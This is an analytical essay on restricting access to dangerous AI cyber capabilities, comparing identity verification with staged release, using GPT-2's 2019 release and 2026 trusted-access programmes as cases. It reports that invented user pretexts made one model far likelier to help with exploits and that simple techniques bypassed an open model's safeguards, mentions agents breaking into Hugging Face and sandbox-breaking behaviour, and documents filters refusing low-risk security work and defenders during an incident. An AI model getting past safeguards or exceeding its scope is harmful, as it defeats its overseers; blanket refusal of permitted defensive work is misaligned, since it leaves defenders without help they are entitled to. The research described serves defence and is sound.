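# Access to dangerous AI capabilities: verifying users versus releasing in stages

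## What is being restricted, and the means of restricting it

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Some can also help with dangerous biology. These abilities save expert labour, which is why network defenders and virologists want them and why criminals might too. A developer that has trained such a model therefore has to decide how much access to give, and to whom. The two main controls are identity gating and staged release. *Identity gating* makes access to a capability depend on what users or organisations can prove about who they are. *Staged release* opens access to a model or capability in successive steps, so that each step can inform the next. Both apply after training.

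A company whose new model can search large bodies of code and find previously unknown flaws could make the model generally available, so that any paying or registered customer can use it without special vetting. It could also give the model to a chosen group, delay the release, or ship a weakened version. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how developers could favour defenders, describes a very similar case. A hypothetical developer wants to reduce flaws in widely used open-source libraries, so it vets security researchers and open-source programmers who could help, then lets them use the flaw-finding system before any broader release.

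*Asymmetry by Design* describes a range of approaches, from promoting access to lower-risk capabilities, through managing access, to denying access by default to all but a few defenders. It criticizes developers for considering how a capability could be misused without systematically asking which defenders could safely use it. Refusing everyone is also risky, because attackers may get similar abilities from freely downloadable models just behind the best ones, from theft, or from their own laboratories, and defenders would then face those attacks without equivalent tools. The paper calls this an "offensive overhang".

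### One request, two purposes

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software's owner did not intend to allow. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or cause damage. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines that have it installed. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and that has no patch.

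A *proof of concept* is a step between finding a flaw and exploiting it: a minimal input or procedure which shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 security tasks, illustrates the steps with an old flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. The analysis identifies poor error handling in one function, which can make the program write outside the memory set aside for it. The proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool. The public exploit opens a command line on somebody else's server.

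Suppose someone gives a model a program's source code and a description of a flaw in it, and asks for a proof of concept. A maintainer would use it to confirm the report and later to check that the patch works, while an attacker would use it as a step toward a weapon, but both would type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to fix the code or to break into it. An ability that serves both protective and harmful purposes is called *dual use*.

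The danger of answering also varies widely between proofs of concept. Saebo and colleagues score each on a four-level scale by how much work it leaves an attacker. A level 1 proof of concept triggers the bug but gives no further control, while a level 4 one does the damage itself, or would after a trivial substitution. To test the scale, they asked two open-weight models to write exploits, both with a working proof of concept and from nothing. At level 4, having the proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo from 11 to 18. The numbers are small, but both models improved at both levels.

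Even specialists often disagree about where a request belongs on this scale. Three security experts scored every proof of concept, and any two of them chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed in 82.4% of comparisons on whether it fell above or below the line between levels 2 and 3. They were judging only the answer, without considering who had asked for it.

It is harder still to tell who is asking, because the text of a request holds no trustworthy evidence of that. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is mundane, but it could also be part of a plan to make a virus that escapes immunity, which an attacker has split into innocent-looking questions. Wybitul calls these grey-zone requests. The rest of the conversation helps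 little, because the user wrote that too and can make up any context.

Saebo and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence before the task in which the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, defending a company's systems, testing a client's network under contract, or running a benchmark. Of the five models they tested on a 50-task subset, three hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and became less helpful with safe ones, answering between 37.0% and 50.7% of them, down from 53.4% without the added sentence. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and with the lab-assignment claim its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. Unchecked claims therefore mostly failed to help honest users, and made one model considerably more useful to a potential attacker.

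Many requests are easy to decide without knowing who is asking. A model should refuse to help steal passwords, and it can explain why a piece of code is unsafe. For requests between these extremes, the text alone is often not enough to decide whether to answer.

### Where a restriction can sit

Most of the available controls depend on where the model runs. With *hosted access*, the developer or a cloud partner runs the model on its own servers, and customers send requests to it. Because every request passes through systems the developer controls, the developer can block or record requests, close accounts, and change the rules later. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download. The developer can choose when to publish them, but afterward it cannot control who uses them or take them back.

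One way to restrict a dangerous capability is to weaken the model itself. "Unlearning" methods try to remove particular knowledge after training. Wybitul notes that capabilities are hard to define, that removing them tends to have side effects, and that many methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Even a perfect method would take the capability away from defenders along with everyone else.

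*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the underlying ability. In February 2026, OpenAI described it as a defence against clearly malicious requests, a modest claim that is probably right. A model trained this way can still base its decision only on what the user writes.

A *classifier safeguard* is a separate automated filter that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. For example, when a request to Opus 5.5 sets off Anthropic's cyber filter, the service switches the conversation to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues counted 5,614 refusals across seven closed-weight models, and 99.5% came from a provider's filter or a fallback like this one. Because the filter is separate from the model, a developer can relax it for one customer without retraining anything. This makes it fairly simple to run a *trusted access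 programme*, in which a developer gives verified users access to capabilities that it blocks for everyone else.

For users without such an exemption, the filters are blunt. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 proofs of concept at the two lower levels of danger. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored highest (0.724) on the benchmark's main measure, which rewards answering safe requests and refusing risky ones. A rule that answers every request for analysis and refuses everything else would score 0.733. Astra almost exactly followed that rule, refusing five of 430 analysis requests and every request of any other type. Its filter appears to sort requests by type of task, without assessing individual cases. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved less uniformly, but it refused lower-risk proofs of concept more often (93.0%)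 than higher-risk ones (75.8%).

The timing of refusals also matters. Nearly all of Astra's refusals came immediately, whereas Opus 4.8 had processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) before the filter stopped it. In twelve refused tasks, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace, so a filter that acts late may let dangerous output through even when the task is recorded as refused.

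The three open-weight models in the same tests refused almost no requests. GLM 5.3 refused none of 1,290, DeepSeek refused five and MiMo refused ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting it, which another host could leave out. The models completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks. The tasks came from published flaws and competition puzzles, and each model tried each task once, so the figures measure willingness and competence on known problems more than the ability to find new ones.

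Model refusals can hinder defenders. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that frontier models refused to help Hugging Face's staff with critical parts of the response, and the staff switched to open-weight models that they ran themselves.

### Who, when, what and under whose eye

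A phrase such as "restricted release" can refer to four different decisions: who gets access, when they get it, which capability they get, and how closely the developer monitors their use. Identity gating determines who gets access, and staged release determines when. People often argue about one of these decisions when they mean another, partly because developers usually announce several together.

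A developer can decide separately who gets access to a model, when they get it and what they may do with it. In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of its text generator GPT-2 without checking identity, publishing ever larger versions over several months and letting anyone download each one. A developer could also verify users without staging the release, by admitting every verified security professional on the first day. Admitted users can still face limits on use. Those whom OpenAI accepted into its pilot programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 had to follow rules against creating or deploying malware, extracting data and testing systems without authorisation.

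Monitoring is the easiest of the four means to forget. A passport check tells the developer about a person only on the day of the check. The developer learns what that person does a month later only if it keeps records and a person or program reviews them. Wybitul proposes monitoring as a middle course for borderline requests, in which the system writes an answer, logs the exchange more closely and adds a safety review before the user sees the answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also lists monitoring separately from the safeguards that block requests.

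None of these controls can replace another. A thief will still want to steal after a six-month delay in release, and verifying a hospital's security team does not get the hospital's machines patched.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough

Developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards, so not every model is subject to all these measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools and without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can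 devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones.

OpenAI must have robust safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level outside the company. For a model at the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models and committed to halting further development until it had.

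OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold, Critical, sooner than that gap suggests it expected. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the first at that level. Between those dates, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these definitions may not last.

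A capability threshold describes the model, not its users. A developer can use it to determine that open access has become too risky, but needs a further argument to choose between verifying users and releasing the model in stages.

### Two pure positions

A developer could withhold the capability from everyone until the world is ready. Nobody would then have to tell honest users from dishonest ones, impostors couldn't talk their way into access, and large companies wouldn't get favoured treatment. The developer could use the time to improve its filters and warn the makers of vulnerable software. But the world would have to prepare without the tool that shows where the flaws are. Only the developer's staff could use it to look for them, and it isn't clear what evidence would show that the world was ready.

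The alternative is to give trustworthy users access now and keep others out for as long as needed. Defenders can start fixing weaknesses immediately, and the restriction does not have to end on a set date, when the capability may still be just as dangerous. But this works only if the verification process can identify well-intentioned people, including those without a famous employer, and if the people admitted stay honest and keep their accounts secure.

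Both positions also depend on attackers not having access to comparable models. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be broadly available soon. If so, the developer does not control how long a delay remains useful, and even a permanent verification requirement protects only until an equivalent model is available without one. The disagreement is then largely about how long that takes and how well the checks work in the meantime, and neither approach offers much protection if the wait is short and the checks are poor.

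Few developers rely on user verification or staged release alone. OpenAI described its February pilot as a way to put its most capable models in defenders' hands first, which covers both who gets access and when. Anthropic also combined the two when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a preview limited to selected organisations and intended to give defenders a head start.

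## Staged release: opening access step by step over time

In a staged release, a developer might publish small versions of a model before large ones, host a model on its own servers before letting anyone download it, or start with a few organisations and admit more later. Each approach gives some outsiders some access early and lets the developer change its plans for the rest of the release.

With a simple delay, nobody outside the developer has the model until its full release. The developer can run its own tests while it waits, but it learns nothing from other people's use. A beta test is more like a staged release, since it also gives outsiders the product before the full launch. But beta testers look for faults, and the company launches once it has fixed them. In a staged release, the developer may hold back the next step even if the model works perfectly, because it would be too useful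 to spammers.

On its first day, a staged release can look exactly like a permanent restriction, because the only difference is whether the developer plans to widen access later. GPT-2, the text generator that gave staged release its name, is an example. Shevlane notes in the doctoral thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence* that OpenAI's approach first looked like a "partial release", and that the company described it as staged only three months later.

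### Dates and conditions

A developer can take the next step on a set date or once a condition is met. For example, it might announce that every paying customer will get the model on 1 March, or promise access once its misuse filter passes a particular test. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, defines staged release as taking place over a "predetermined amount of time", which fits a set date better than a condition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes an example of a condition. In the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, a developer starts with registered users, who reach the model through an application programming interface (API, a connection for other software), and widens access after successful monitoring.

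A set date for widening access is easy to check and lets other companies plan, but it arrives whether or not anyone has used the time to prepare. A condition ties access to readiness, but someone has to choose the test and judge the result. If the test is too hard, the restriction becomes permanent even if nobody decided it should be.

A developer can also set a rough release date and reserve the right to cancel. If there is little evidence either way, this developer will go ahead with the release, whereas one that had set a true condition would keep waiting. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 became a plan of this kind, which is probably why OpenAI released the full model.

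### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue a few lines of text, often coherently, for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model.

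OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. Some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, on the grounds that this side had so far had little thoughtful input.

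OpenAI released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The counts used here are OpenAI's later figures, which are slightly higher for the three smaller models than those in its first posts.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the largest | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
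| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, a first detection method |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and kept track of who else was building similar models. In May it listed what it had weighed before releasing the second size, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, what uses had appeared in public, what experts suspected about uses nobody could see, and how soon others might publish something similar. OpenAI also considered its belief that many actors could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter one.

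While OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public one size at a time, it also chose partners who could study the unreleased sizes. In May it began sharing the two largest models with people working on AI and security, and in August it named four research institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on specialised material). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a technical report by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, covers both practices and describes the time between releases as time for analysing risks and benefits.

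The first results made OpenAI more cautious. In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had selected the GPT-2 articles from among its samples to imitate a disinformation campaign. OpenAI still planned to release the largest model "in a few months", but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this.

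By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet published a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling were the first outside OpenAI to do so. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training their version at about $50,000 of cloud computing and made it available for download. It predicted words about as well as the original on most test texts. They argued that OpenAI's strategy wouldn't work because it depended on the model being hard to copy.

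OpenAI released its own largest GPT-2 model in November. By then, Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the model sizes. The scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI was more inclined to release the largest model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one. The Middlebury researchers had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done it.

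That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Anyone could download the published models and run them in private, so OpenAI could see only public traces of their use, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Nine months without visible misuse might mean that the model was fairly harmless, that criminals were slow to adopt it, or that they hid their use of it. It was still enough to proceed, because the release was set to go ahead on schedule unless there was a reason to stop it.

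OpenAI would not have released the largest model in November if it had made reliable detection of machine-written text a condition. In August it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which it considered too low to use without other evidence. Others had published even larger models since August, so waiting longer would probably have protected very few people. OpenAI acknowledged those releases but still finished its plan, to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

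### From withholding files to controlling access

Later writers treated GPT-2's release as a precedent, though not always as one to copy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, says OpenAI staged the release to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. It recommends that independent auditors examine models during a staged release. Auditors who get early access from the developer may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, so the survey proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

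In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) objects to the method itself. OpenAI had published smaller models because they wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. Limiting a model's size is therefore a very imprecise control, because it weakens good uses along with bad ones. Shevlane also gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive answers and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

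Shevlane's alternative, structured access, relies mainly on hosting the model, so that people can use it as a tool without possessing it. Shevlane counts the release of GPT-2 as only "selective disclosure" of information. A developer that controls access can stage a release in much finer steps. It can open one function to one group for a month, which it cannot do by publishing a file.

In 2023 Solaiman, who had moved to Hugging Face, arranged the releases of the previous five years along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list, because the other levels describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment, while staging describes a move from one level to another. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 could count as downloadable today, but places it under staged release because of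 how its release began. DALL·E 2, an image generator, similarly moved from OpenAI's own site to an API after seven months. For staging, the gradient is most useful as a list of possible stages. Solaiman gives no standard time between them, but observes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

### Five premises

The argument for staged release depends on five premises:

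1. Waiting changes something that affects the risk.
2. Somebody uses the time.
3. Early steps reveal the risks of later ones.
4. Rivals do not supply the capability in the meantime.
5. The developer can reverse a step that goes badly.

Staged release and a simple delay both depend on the same assumptions about waiting, use of the time and rivals. Only early evidence and reversibility give a developer a reason to release access in steps rather than simply delay it.

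Waiting helps only if the same capability would do less harm later; if defences don't improve, a delay only postpones the harm. GPT-2 was as good at writing spam in November as it had been in February, and detection, the defence that many people hoped for, had hardly improved since August. Developers can also wait at the wrong time. In a retrospective quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compared such decisions to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. Some harms do shrink with preparation, however. A known software flaw can't be used against a machine once someone installs the patch, whereas a few months' delay doesn't make readers immune to persuasive lies. It is therefore more plausible that waiting reduces harm from cyber capabilities than from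 text generators like GPT-2, the model that started the practice.

A problem with the second premise is that people who could prepare may need the model the developer is withholding. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own text. Shevlane's thesis recounts that many other researchers also felt well placed to study the risks and objected to being kept out. OpenAI partly addressed this by giving its partners the full model and everyone sample texts from all four model sizes. Researchers could do a good deal with the texts alone, since OpenAI's own detector used much smaller models, of 125 and 355 million parameters, trained to recognise the largest model's output. But fixed samples can't show what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the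 model or changes how it picks words, and OpenAI found that fine-tuning made detection less accurate. OpenAI also had only four partner institutions, which is rather few for a problem presented as a concern for society at large.

Evidence from early steps can mislead. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. If so, criminals would ignore a weak model even if they would eagerly use a strong one, and little misuse in the first stage would not show that later stages are safe. But a developer can still learn things from early steps that depend less on the model's strength, such as whether its monitoring works, what honest users want, and how quickly other groups copy the work, which OpenAI learned a lot about in 2019.

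For GPT-2, the premise about rivals failed within about six months. Shevlane attributes this to little coordination in the research community, progress in small increments, and the many groups that could afford to train the model. The problem grows as computing gets cheaper. By 2024, Willison put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the Brown students' $50,000, because models in that class vary more than twelvefold in size.

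However, rivals did show some restraint. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the large versions of their own text generator, Grover. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. The person who wrote *Addendum* had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replica alone and also held it back. Voluntary restraint can delay a release by months, but it ends as soon as one capable group disagrees, and the Brown students sincerely argued that publishing was safer.

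The fifth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can close an account or withdraw a function, but someone who has already obtained a working exploit will still have it, and customers who have built products on a function will resist its removal. Stopping further use can still greatly reduce the damage, especially if the developer notices the problem while few people have access, which is a good reason to make the early steps small.

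### A capability that only the largest model has

Suppose a developer trains four sizes of a model and only the largest can write working exploits. The developer releases the three smaller models over nine months, monitors them carefully and finds no working exploits, because those models can't write them. It then releases the largest. The developer has learned nothing about the danger from the earlier releases, and their clean record may have made it more confident than simply waiting would have.

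GPT-2's credibility scores rose gradually with size, and the last increase was the smaller of the two, so GPT-2 did not obviously pose this problem. But OpenAI didn't have to guess the largest model's score from the smaller ones, because its work with partners included testing the largest model's own text before its public release. Publishing the smaller sizes first was unnecessary for getting this evidence.

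A developer that suspects a sudden jump can therefore keep the model the same and widen the group of users instead. The first users then get the dangerous capability at full strength, as the organisations admitted to Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026. Publishing a small model may show what criminals do, but only with a weak tool. Giving the full model to a trusted few shows what honest experts can do with it, but not what criminals would do, which is what the developer most needs to know before general availability. Tests in which experts play the attacker can narrow this gap, and a developer that hosts the model can detect some attempts at misuse as access widens. I expect some of the gap to remain until strangers have the model.

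### A release that nobody can take back

The fifth premise fails completely for open weights, since the developer cannot recall them and, as Shevlane points out, recipients can easily pass them on. None of GPT-2's four public steps could be reversed. If OpenAI had discovered a wave of fraud using the 774-million-parameter model in September, it could have cancelled the November release but not recalled the August one.

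Early releases may also help others build the models held back for later stages. *Addendum* gives this as a reason for withholding even an imperfect replica, since someone could start from it and save much of the computing needed for a more powerful model. In a milder case at Brown, Gokaslan and colleagues built their copy mainly on Grover's code but prepared their training text with the encoder that OpenAI had published at an early stage, alongside its small models. Their copy made the last stage of OpenAI's release less important.

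Staging can still help before an irreversible step if the earlier steps are reversible. In 2022 Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the company lost its chance to use what it was learning. A developer that takes this approach has to protect the weights until it publishes them, including from the people it trusts with early copies.

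The final step, publishing the weights, also needs a stricter trigger. A developer can close a hosted release that goes wrong and try again, so it may be reasonable to move ahead on a set date with incomplete evidence. Published weights can't be recalled, so releasing them on a set date seems hard to justify unless equivalent models are already available. The developer should have to show that the capability is safe to publish, whereas OpenAI in 2019 needed only to find no strong sign that publishing was unsafe.

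## How long a head start lasts and what defenders do with it

A *head start* is the time between defenders' first access to a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one. Staged release relies on this time being long enough for repairs and on defenders using it. Several developers gave defenders early access to cyber models in 2026, which provided some evidence on both points, though much of it comes from the developers.

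Some policy writers, including Helen Toner, call this period an *adaptation buffer*. They argue that keeping a dangerous capability from attackers forever is unrealistic because, whatever any one developer does, other companies catch up and some of them publish their models. But for a while only a few companies have the capability, and everyone else can use that time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes the same argument about "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

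This buffer comes from the developer's lead over its rivals, and restricting access only stops attackers from using the developer's own model in the meantime. The developer can protect the lead a little by making its model harder to copy. Rivals can train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic believes this happens on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic reported that its countermeasures cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. That might slow rivals, but it won't stop them from improving by other means.

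### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates of the lead compare closed models with open-weight ones, because attackers can run an open-weight model privately and remove its safeguards. AISI tested two recent open-weight models, looked for older closed models with similar scores, and counted the months between their release dates.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks, including one that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured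 through most of 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A more important limit is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The lag therefore measures how long an earlier head start lasted. Anyone who uses it to plan for the current one assumes that open-weight developers will copy a large jump as quickly as they copied smaller ones.

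Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a similar figure for general ability. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But general ability is an imperfect guide to cyber ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index made for cyber tasks and found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The lag also varies by task outside cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

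### Testing the forecast for Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in early April through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

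Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. If they are right about the model's abilities, the head start lasted about four months from the April announcement.

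Their evidence includes ExploitBench, a set of tests on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4% of a random sample of 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did so on those tasks.

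Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. Anthropic's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Most likely, GLM-5.3 had caught up on some tasks, including exploits against one browser component, but trailed on others.

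A joint British and American test of another Chinese model supports this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was getting close on that test but was far behind on ExploitBench, where it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice. The best models achieved this in 20 of 41 cases on average.

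Anthropic's forecast could still prove literally correct, since it was about "many" companies and the threshold for "Mythos-class" is vague. But one downloadable model is enough to end defenders' head start, and one that could do much of the same work arrived well before December. GPT-5.5's appearance in April mattered less because a closed rival that also restricts access does not end the head start in the same way.

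Later tests also suggest a small gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a WIRED report on two simulated break-ins run by the evaluation company Vals. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI reserves for approved users met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's. There, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. But an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol, since each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

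A defender planning for the next model should probably count on about four months and treat anything beyond that as a bonus.

### Access is not yet use

Some criminals take time to change their methods after a capable model becomes available. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) wrote in mid-September that attackers were using AI for phishing messages, cloned websites and some parts of attacks, but that he had seen little evidence of them routinely using it to create zero-days. His best guess was that they didn't need to, because old flaws that many organisations had never patched still gave them easy ways in. He expected criminals to switch quickly once AI could do the whole job.

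Six weeks later the situation was less calm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included GitLab, a widely used platform for storing code. Lambert thought this was when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, but he also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because a successful head start would also produce one as defenders found, fixed and disclosed flaws.

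Slow adoption by criminals effectively lengthens defenders' head start, whether or not anyone planned it. Relying on this extra time is risky, because the first sign that it had ended would be successful attacks.

### What early users found

By June, Anthropic's initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 per partner. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) says that some organisations in the early programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one is not limited to serious flaws. In both cases, the participants counted their own findings, and Anthropic, which sells the model, published the total.

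The speed of the searches is easier to believe, because it fits what happened at several organisations. One analyst at Booz Allen, a consulting firm, used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, a job the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. In an earlier collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

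Mediafax also carries a summary of research that doesn't rely on participants' own totals. The research compares 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or about 36 more per firm each month against a baseline of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The Glasswing firms' in-house teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, while independent researchers who hunt for flaws for rewards moved on to other companies' software.

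That lower figure is probably the better guide, since large non-Chinese firms resemble the participants more closely. It may even understate AI's contribution, because firms outside the programme could use other good models. It could instead be too high, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they may have been about to invest more in security anyway. Still, disclosed flaws are more informative than raw findings, because companies usually disclose a flaw only once they have a fix.

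OpenAI's early results also include both flaws found and flaws fixed. In June, The Hacker News (2026) listed the company's claims for its Daybreak programme, including 24 exploits that let a user with limited rights on a Linux machine gain greater control. The programme also found a 23-year-old memory flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber and credited it with new research on the kernel at the core of Linux. It named Mozilla among the companies already using the model. The June results came from earlier models, so they don't measure how good GPT-6 Cyber is.

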